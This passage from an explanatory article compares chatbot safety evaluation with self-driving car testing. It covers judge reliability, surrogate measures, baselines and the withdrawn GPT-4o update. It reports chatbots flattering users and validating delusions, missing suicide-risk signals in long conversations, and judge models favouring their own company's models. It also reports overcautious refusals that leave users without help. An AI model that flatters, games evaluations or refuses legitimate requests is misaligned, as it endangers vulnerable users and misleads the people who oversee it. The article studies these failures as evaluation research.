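| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). One of these users was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. When asked how to lose weight without a gym, the model recommended eating fewer calories than the body uses, weighing in once or twice a week and taking waist measurements. It didn't advise people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional until the end of its answer.

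Real users might prevent this by describing their circumstances, so the researchers added one, three or five facts to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings. Professionals ranked facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one. The rankings were very similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five facts in common for health questions. A gap remained even when the question included the five most relevant facts. For highly vulnerable users of Claude Sonnet 4, it shrank from 2.2 points to 1.4 in health and from 1.7 to 0.9 in finance.

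Kempermann and colleagues describe their study as exploratory. They had only three profiles for each theme and level of vulnerability, used single questions without memory, relied on what people said they would disclose, and didn't check o3's scores against human experts. Their instructions let o3 score a reply one point lower if the user was highly vulnerable, so up to half of the two-point fall may come from the instructions. One of their two published examples is also debatable. They fault a reply for telling a man with credit card debt to put a small inheritance in savings, but the reply's next step included paying off high-interest debt. The study is good evidence that a rater who ignores the user will miss risks, but weak evidence of how large those risks are.

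In a simulated test, the tester writes the user's profile and can give all of it to the judge. In real conversations, the judge has only what the user disclosed, so a failure rate measured on them will tend to leave out harms that depend on undisclosed facts.

### How well judge models agree with clinicians

Raw agreement between a judge model and an expert can be misleading. If two raters each label 90% of replies harmless at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha and Cohen's kappa, which are 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

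Correcting for chance agreement can make a big difference. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, a model agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Bentley and colleagues found higher agreement for the suicide-risk test VERA-MH, where clinicians and a judge model applied the same detailed scoring guide to 90 simulated conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

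*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, agreed with the majority of clinicians in 91% of decisions. But most of these decisions were about whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation. In the 58 cases where one did, alpha was 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 that Bentley and colleagues took as the minimum for reliable agreement.

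Judges can also be too strict or too lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of models rated clinical safety almost a full point lower than clinicians did. By contrast, in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the physician Koyar Afrasyab found judges too lenient. After he deleted part of the user's last message, four judge models rated 66% to 84% of the chatbot replies as appropriately cautious, compared with 52% for one independent clinician and 70% for another. Judges also tended to rate models from their own company higher, enough to change which model appeared safest.

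*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested an instruction that told models to list missing evidence and avoid firm conclusions without it. The instruction reduced unsafe, overconfident answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, GPT-5.4-nano, and by 13.1 points according to another, Claude Sonnet 5. The judges disagreed on 1,162 of 3,534 answers, and GPT-5.4-nano was the stricter one in all but 15 of these. Two physicians reviewed 46 answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and found all of them safe. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano caught all six answers that most physicians considered unsafe, but also flagged 45% of the safe ones.

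### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 10,000. A judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags only 1% of the safe conversations. That is half the false-alarm rate implied by Afrasyab's small sample for Claude Sonnet 5, the more accurate of his two judges. In a million conversations, the judge flags

$$100 + 0.01\times 999{,}900 = 10{,}099.$$

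Suppose a grader checks one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It flags all 100 but also wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations are harmful. The measured failure rate is 1.01%, about 100 times the true rate of 0.01%. Testing more conversations doesn't reduce this error, because the grader still flags the same share of harmless ones.

In principle, the tester can subtract the false alarms. If the judge catches every failure and has a false-alarm rate $a$, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

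$$R=\frac{m-a}{1-a}.$$

But this correction requires knowing $a$ very precisely. If the tester assumes 1% and the real figure is 1.02%, the corrected estimate is three failures in 10,000 instead of one, and if the real figure is 0.98%, the estimate is negative. Limiting this error to 20% of the true failure rate would take about 95 million safe conversations that experts had already checked.

It takes less work to have clinicians review everything the judge flags. Reviewing the 10,099 flagged conversations at one minute each takes 168 hours. But if clinicians wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they add 100 cases and double the estimated failure rate. They also won't find harmful answers that the judge missed unless they review a sample of the conversations it passed.

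Comparing two chatbots with the same judge avoids the problem only if the judge makes equally many mistakes on both. Afrasyab's results suggest that this isn't always so. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge instead of Claude Sonnet 5, the share of answers labelled unsafe was 54 percentage points higher for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only about 5 points higher for Grok 4.3. Two chatbots that differ only in writing style could therefore appear to differ in safety.

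### Near misses on the road

Testers can reliably tell when a car has crashed, but collisions are too rare to provide quick feedback. Traffic engineers therefore also use surrogate measures, which track frequent, easily measured events in place of a rare harm. In the 1980s the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who counted traffic conflicts by hand.

One common measure is time to collision, which the Michigan cut-in tests also used. A 12-metre gap closing at 8 m/s gives 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a near miss. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) reviewed 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. The basic form of time to collision works when one car follows another. When paths cross, engineers can use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot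 and the next entering it.

Hard braking is even easier to record, because recording it requires no information about other vehicles. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had higher crash rates, even after the researchers accounted for road type, ramps and other features.

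This link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient relating hard braking to crashes was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the rate of hard braking goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. The braking data also came from a recent month, while the crash data went back years.

This study shows that hard braking can help identify dangerous roads, but not that a car which brakes hard less often is safer. In one group of Waymo's pedestrian scenarios, the more cautious version of the software braked harder.

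Disengagements have a worse record as a measure of safety. A disengagement occurs when an automated car leaves automated mode, often because the test driver takes over. California used to require companies to report all of them, including precautionary ones, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. The state changed its rules on April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says it dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks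 and Transit*.

### From near misses to a crash rate

A count of near misses doesn't by itself give a crash rate. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to estimate one. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies it to data from Waymo's sensors. For each pair of vehicles in conflict, the method takes the smallest time to collision, fits a curve to these values, and extends the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch. In its standard form, the probability of a crash per encounter is

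$$P = 1-\exp\left[-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{m}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}\right],$$

where $m$ is the location of the curve (roughly, a typical smallest time to collision), $s$ is its spread, and $\xi$ describes how quickly the curve falls off towards a crash.

The result can depend heavily on $\xi$. For a typical value of 3 seconds and a spread of 0.3 seconds, the formula gives about three crashes in 10,000 encounters when $\xi$ is 0.05 and about one in a million when $\xi$ is −0.05. The two curves are similar where most of the data lie, so a tester needs many severe near misses to tell them apart.

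The method also covers only the kinds of near miss that go into it. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) points out that most such models include only conflicts between vehicles and leave out near misses with kerbs and barriers. A car that never comes close to other vehicles but often clips the kerb would look safe in such a model.

### What could stand in for harm in a conversation

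Li and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' two conditions for a useful surrogate. It should have similar causes to the harm it stands for, and its frequency should correlate strongly with that of the harm. For chatbots, missed crisis referrals and agreement with false beliefs are plausible surrogates under the first condition. A person at risk of suicide who gets no referral may not find help, and a chatbot that agrees with a man's belief in his mission may strengthen that belief.

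Such events are common enough to measure. In SAFE-Teen, Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Chatbots without special instructions failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the cases where that criterion applied. Measuring a rate of 52% to within 20% of its true value requires about 90 independent cases, while measuring a rate of one in 10,000 that precisely requires about 960,000.

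But different surrogates can lead to different conclusions. Mock and colleagues also ran the test with an instruction that gave the user's age range and asked for extra care. The failure rate fell from 54% to 15% for emotional dependence but stayed at 52% for indirect suicide risk. A developer who tracked only emotional dependence would think the instruction had solved most of the problem.

The second condition is harder to check. Simulated teenagers can't be harmed, so neither SAFE-Teen nor VERA-MH can show whether chatbots that miss fewer referrals also have fewer users who hurt themselves. Li and colleagues were able to compare hard braking with crashes because both states publish crash records. A similar chatbot study might ask users for permission to link their conversations to medical records, then check whether missed referrals predict emergency admissions. It would have to account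 for how ill the users were at the start. People in crisis give a chatbot more chances to miss a referral and are also more likely to be admitted to hospital, so missed referrals and admissions could be correlated even if the chatbot had no effect.

Another problem with counting agreement with false beliefs is that much of it is harmless. A chatbot that accepts a user's lucky number makes the same kind of error as one that accepts the man's mission, but the consequences are very different. A useful measure would have to count only beliefs that the user might act on dangerously, which again requires facts about the user.

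The closest thing to a near miss may be a safe reply that the chatbot reached by luck. Several models write out reasoning before they answer, and Mock and colleagues had a judge check whether this saved reasoning mentioned the relevant risk. Across nine chatbots, when the reasoning did not mention the risk, 66% of the replies failed and 34% did not. Developers could count that 34% as near misses, much as engineers count cars that narrowly miss each other. The count would be approximate, because saved reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the reply.

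Developers can also improve a surrogate without making anyone safer. A chatbot that adds a crisis number to every reply would never miss a referral, just as a car that never leaves its garage has no near misses. Added caution can also make a chatbot less useful. With Afrasyab's instruction to avoid firm conclusions, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases with enough information for a diagnosis. The drop was 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 58 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Testers who use caution as a surrogate should therefore also measure how often the chatbot still helps.

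### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

A failure rate is easier to interpret when compared with the rate people would have had without the system. Waymo mainly compares its crash rate with that of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways.

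Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is

$$0.7\times 6 + 0.3\times 2 = 4.8.$$

At 3.5 crashes per million miles, Waymo would look 25% worse than human drivers before the adjustment and 27% better after it. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the adjustment can't account for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

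Another correction is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This gives a benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so any unreported crashes make those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

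The unit of counting matters too. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so the human rate it compares them with must also count vehicles. Counting crashes instead would understate the human rate by almost half.

### The attentive reference driver

The average driver may be too low a standard for approving a car, because that average includes drunk drivers. Waymo therefore uses a model of an attentive driver, NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), in its collision-avoidance tests. Waymo's software had to match the model's performance in every group of scenarios.

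The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. It depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, so the model responds sooner to a car that swerves than to one that drifts. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) adds that NIEON can both brake and steer away. When it brakes, it increases the braking force at a steady rate up to a maximum.

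Kusano and colleagues can make the NIEON standard stricter by shortening its response time, which is like choosing a quicker group of human drivers. They use a shorter time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. But NIEON can't be a benchmark for crashes per mile, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

### Choosing a baseline for advice

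The alternatives to a chatbot differ from one another much more than two drivers do. Without a chatbot, the woman on warfarin might ask a pharmacist, search the web, ask a friend, or take the ibuprofen without checking. The figures below are invented, but they show how the choice of alternative affects the conclusion.

| What she would do without the chatbot | Harmful outcomes per 10,000 people | Share of users |
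|---|---|---|
| Ask a pharmacist | 5 | 10% |
| Search the web | 60 | 50% |
| Ask a friend | 200 | 20% |
| Decide without help | 150 | 20% |
| Weighted average | about 100 | 100% |

If the chatbot causes 20 harmful outcomes per 10,000 people, it is four times as dangerous as the pharmacist but 80% safer than the average alternative. That average is the equivalent of Waymo's ordinary-driver benchmark, and it depends on who uses the chatbot. If 90% of users would otherwise have asked a pharmacist and 10% would have searched the web, the average would be about 10, and the same chatbot would nearly double the harm. A developer therefore needs to know what its users would have done otherwise, which it can only partly learn from surveys.

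A clinician can also serve as a reference for individual scenarios, much like NIEON. The tester would give an attentive clinician the same message and history as the chatbot, let the clinician ask questions, and require the chatbot to do at least as well. This needs no data on how often people consult clinicians. But the result depends on which clinician is chosen, as the gap between Afrasyab's two independent raters suggests, so a tester would need several clinicians and a rule for combining their answers.

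The baseline also affects how testers should score refusals. U-SafeBench counts every refusal of a risky request as safe. But a woman who gets no answer about ibuprofen still has a sore back, and she will turn to one of the alternatives in the table. At the shares shown there, 10,000 refusals would lead to about 100 harmful outcomes, five times as many as the chatbot's imperfect advice would cause.

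## When the system changes its user, and the developer changes the system

A measured failure rate predicts future failures only if the situations a system meets don't depend on how it behaved earlier, and if people use the same system that the developer tested. In the formula for the overall failure rate, $R=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$, the first condition keeps the base distribution $p$ fixed, and the second keeps the failure probabilities $f$ fixed. Both conditions hold only roughly for cars, and less well for chatbots.

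### When a recording can't react

Log replay is the simplest way to let new software drive through a recorded trip. Everyone else moves along their recorded paths, which works as long as the car does roughly what it did in the recording.

Suppose the automated car originally drove at a steady 20 m/s with another car 20 metres behind it. The new software detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes gently, at 3 m/s². The car behind keeps to its recorded path instead of slowing down as a real driver would, so it hits the automated car after about 3.7 seconds.

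Montali, Lambert and colleagues call this growing difference from the recording "pose divergence" in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). Replayed road users seem much too aggressive because they never give way. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules, such as adjusting their speed to the car ahead, are too accommodating, so software that often brakes for no reason could look safer than it is.

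Waymo therefore set up a public competition for simulated road users that react as people do. Each entry receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It has to continue each scene 32 times, since real traffic could have continued in many ways. Each continuation lasts eight seconds, with every movement updated ten times a second.

The score depends on how probable the real continuation is, judging by the 32 simulated ones. For speed, the organisers sort a car's simulated speeds into a histogram and find the bin that contains its recorded speed. If a quarter of the simulated values fall into that bin, the recorded speed has a likelihood of 0.25. They average these likelihoods over time, on a logarithmic scale, and repeat this for eight other measures, including acceleration, distance to the nearest object and time to collision.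 The final score is a weighted average of all nine, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, and one that moved everything straight ahead at constant speed scored 0.287. Submitting the real recording 32 times would score 0.722 rather than 1, because a car's speed changes during the eight seconds and its values fall into more than one bin. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports a score of 0.653 for SUMO, a rule-based simulator, in the 2024 competition, though scores from different years may not be comparable.

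A good score mainly shows that ordinary traffic looks right. The recordings contain few close calls, and several teams designed their entries to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers, so removing collisions can make a simulation less realistic. If a program discards every simulated future that contains a collision, it may also discard collisions that the automated car caused. The rules also left out road users who enter the scene after the start, such as a child who runs out from behind a van.

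Eight seconds is still long enough for many traffic conflicts to begin and end. The drivers then part, and the next driver the car meets usually knows nothing about the conflict.

### How a reply changes later conversations

A chatbot often talks to the same person more than once. Its reply affects the user's next message, and can affect what the user believes the next day and what the product stores in memory. When OpenAI's researchers replayed recorded ChatGPT conversations to new models, they generated only the next reply. The recorded user never had to react to that reply, so the researchers avoided the problem of the car behind, but they also couldn't measure the new reply's later effects.

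This can reverse a comparison between two versions. Let $p_A$ be the distribution of situations that users reach with the old version, A, and $p_B$ the distribution with the new version, B. Replaying A's conversations to B measures

$$\sum_x p_A(x)\,f_B(x), \quad\text{but the rate after release is}\quad \sum_x p_B(x)\,f_B(x).$$

Suppose 1% of A's conversations involve a user with a dangerous false belief, and A gives a harmful answer in 5% of those. B gives one in only 4%, but it is more flattering, and over several months the share of conversations with such users rises to 2%. Harmful answers would fall from 5 to 4 per 10,000 conversations in the replay but rise to 8 per 10,000 in real use.

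The harm can also build up even if a rater would not call any single reply a failure. Take the man who believes he has a mission to save the city, and suppose that each session multiplies the odds of his acting on that belief by 1.1. If the probability starts at 10%, it reaches 43% after 20 sessions, which is five weeks at four sessions a week. No session adds more than about 2.3 percentage points, so a rater who checks one session at a time might pass all 20.

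Conversation logs from real cases are consistent with such a process but can't establish how much the chatbot contributed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Conversations tended to continue for substantially longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. The researchers note that such messages could cause excessive use or result from it. Many participants came from a support group, so the logs also can't show how common these cases are.

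### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safety training. OpenAI didn't say how often this happened.

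*DelusionEval* used 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had newer models write replies to the users' messages. As in OpenAI's replays, the researchers never fed a new reply back into the conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the usual history of up to 20 messages, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added the 350 messages that came before.

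Conversation length still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. The adjustment matters because longer histories may contain more bad replies for a model to imitate. An extra 100 messages raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship-building behaviour, such as declaring love, by about 6, but had no detectable effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm. These results apply to conversations that had already gone badly, and they rely on scores from an AI judge that was right about 78% of the time.

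OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. With the new measures, safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

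OpenAI doesn't give the rates before the change, so the 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The company also tested ordinary chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

### What memory does to agreement

Safety summaries use memory to make a chatbot more careful, but ordinary memory can make it more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 American students who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, which they adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

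Without any context, this happened in 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 73% from GPT-4.1 Mini. A memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. The full conversations raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic by 15 points even after unrelated, computer-generated conversations, so at least part of the effect can come simply from having a long context.

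A second experiment, in *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), suggests why distilled memory may be worse than the original conversation. The researchers generated short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked a model a related question that it could answer correctly without context. They gave the model either the whole conversation or notes from one of three commercial memory systems, and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

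| What the model received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

For the moral questions, Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 notes per conversation. Such notes tend to keep what the user said but omit the assistant's objections, so with Mem0 it made almost no difference whether the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported or criticised the user's mistake. But the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake.

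The same mechanism can also help. When users had expressed correct beliefs, the notes led models to correct 72% to 87% of their initially wrong answers to moral questions and 38% to 43% of those to science questions. Testers therefore need to check both which facts a memory system keeps and how the model uses them.

GPT-5.1's result in the first study doesn't show whether newer models have overcome the problem. GPT-5.2, a later model, was strongly affected in the second study, which used a different task and different memory systems.

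### Trials with real users

These experiments measure what the model writes. To find out whether people change, researchers have to follow them over time, ideally after assigning them at random to different chatbots or to none. Such trials have mostly found little or no effect.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. They found no significant overall difference in social health or relationships. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported larger effects on their social lives, but the researchers hadn't assigned that trait at random.

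Google DeepMind tested personalisation by having 992 people discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). The chatbot had notes from earlier sessions for one group, answers from a survey for another, and no personal information for a third. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and personalisation made no significant difference to this. It also didn't make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions. After five days, people in the notes group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the survey group did not.

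Two larger trials changed how the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activations to make it seek a personal relationship with the user more or less strongly. 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at ending the conversations grew. Using the chatbot brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health, and giving the model access to earlier chats had no effect on its appeal.

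*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility was no different. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so this small effect didn't depend on stored notes.

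Heavy users often do worse, but the reason is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier at the end, even after adjusting for their initial loneliness. However, participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed continuing users twice and linked heavier use to lower well-being through less time spent with people in person, with almost no direct link remaining.

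A chatbot designed for well-being can help. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a random half of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as contacting a friend. Over six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, and their loneliness fell faster. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so part of the result may be explained by students with the app expecting it to help. Three of the six researchers have ties to the company behind the app.

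Together, these trials are good evidence against large average effects from a few minutes of use a day over several weeks, but weak evidence about rare, severe harm. If one user in 10,000 developed a dangerous delusion within a month, a trial with 2,028 people would have an 82% chance of including no such case. The participants also used chatbots far less than the people in the worst cases. In Fang and colleagues' trial, they averaged about five minutes a day, whereas the 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected average more than 20,000 messages each.

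### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The chatbot in these examples has mostly stayed the same while its users changed, but developers also replace the model, sometimes without users knowing. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

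OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed its tests. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also tried the new model with a small share of real users, whose ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked it.

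Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests, although staff had discussed the risk before. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions.

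A larger user trial might not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a short trial can also overestimate how much people will like a friendly model after a month. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions change over time.

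OpenAI's update combined several changes, which made the problem harder to find. Each change, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Five changes allow 26 combinations of two or more, so testing each change separately leaves most possibilities untested. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

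After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when user trials looked good.

### Comparing an old version with a new one

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Waymo used its scenario library this way, with a separate requirement for each group of conflicts. OpenAI's release tests had no such requirement for sycophancy.

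Adding a missing test fixes one omission but may leave others. A collision check detects a crash whatever caused it, including a fault no engineer had thought of. A chatbot test usually looks for particular kinds of failure, so a new kind can go unnoticed even in conversations the developer has tested. This is a reason to take expert testers' vague impressions seriously, since testers can react to a change that nobody has defined yet.

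A developer who tests a new version of a chatbot on a collection of past failures should also run the old version on them again. In *DelusionEval*, every newer model showed less delusion-related behaviour than the original transcripts did, but so did GPT-4o when the researchers reran it on the same histories. Its rate was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, at least 64% of which came from GPT-4o. The researchers had selected passages in which the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at such passages often turns out better by chance.

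The reruns allow a fairer comparison, which shows that newer models aren't always safer. Delusion-related behaviour rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4.

### One fault, many users

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but cars with the same software share its faults, so any of Cruise's robotaxis might have misjudged the articulated bus that one of them hit in 2023. The cars may also depend on the same network or control centre, which is one way a whole fleet can stop at once, as Apollo Go's appeared to do in Wuhan.

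Chatbot users share a model in the same way. In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first statement. Suppose 1% of them take blood thinners and one in 200 of those asks about painkillers in a given week. If an update makes the chatbot stop warning about ibuprofen, up to 25,000 people could get the same dangerous answer that week. A pharmacist who made the same mistake would endanger only the pharmacy's customers. A fault in driving software also usually spreads more slowly, because each car has to meet the situation that triggers it.

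An average failure rate can hide this risk. Suppose two chatbots each have 500 million conversations a week and fail, on average, once in a million conversations. Every version of the first chatbot fails at that rate, so it has about 500 failures a week. The second has 100 versions, each in use for the same length of time. Ninety-nine never fail, and one fails once in 10,000 conversations, which means about 50,000 failures a week while that version is in use. Nobody could predict those failures from the other versions' long record without any.

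Such a fault can be easy to find before release. In 3 million test conversations, the bad version would fail about 300 times. But the developer has to test that exact version, include the users it harms, and use a judge that recognises the failure.

A shared model also allows a quick repair, since restoring an earlier version corrects the replies for everyone. But this doesn't undo the effects on users who, for example, quit a job or stopped a medicine on the faulty version's encouragement. Any notes the product stored while that version was running can also influence the restored model's replies.

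Replacing a model can itself cause distress. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to emotional attachment, cites an analysis that documented grief in an online community for people with AI partners when one model version replaced another. A developer who withdraws a model because it encourages attachment may therefore hurt the users who are most attached to it.

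## Staged release, incident reports and safety cases

Some faults appear only in real use. Self-driving companies try to limit the damage by releasing their cars in stages, reporting crashes, recalling faulty software and writing out the argument that a release is safe enough. Chatbot companies do some of this, but outsiders can check much less of it.

### From a safety driver to a wider area

A self-driving car company usually starts testing with a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who can take over. It then removes the driver in a small area and later expands that area. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and serving the public. Each stage produces evidence for the next and limits how many people a fault can affect.

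Waymo launched its first commercial taxi service, in the Phoenix area, in December 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. By June 2026, it had driven 92.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Even the first stage carries risk. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's safety driver wasn't watching the road. People find it hard to stay alert when a machine seldom needs them, so a safety driver can become a weaker safeguard as the car improves.

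### Crash reports

Since 2021, an American regulation, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days. They must report less severe ones monthly, but since June 2025 only if the property damage exceeds a threshold. A company has to file even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it.

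NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would need these details to link a crash to a particular release or to a badly defined domain.

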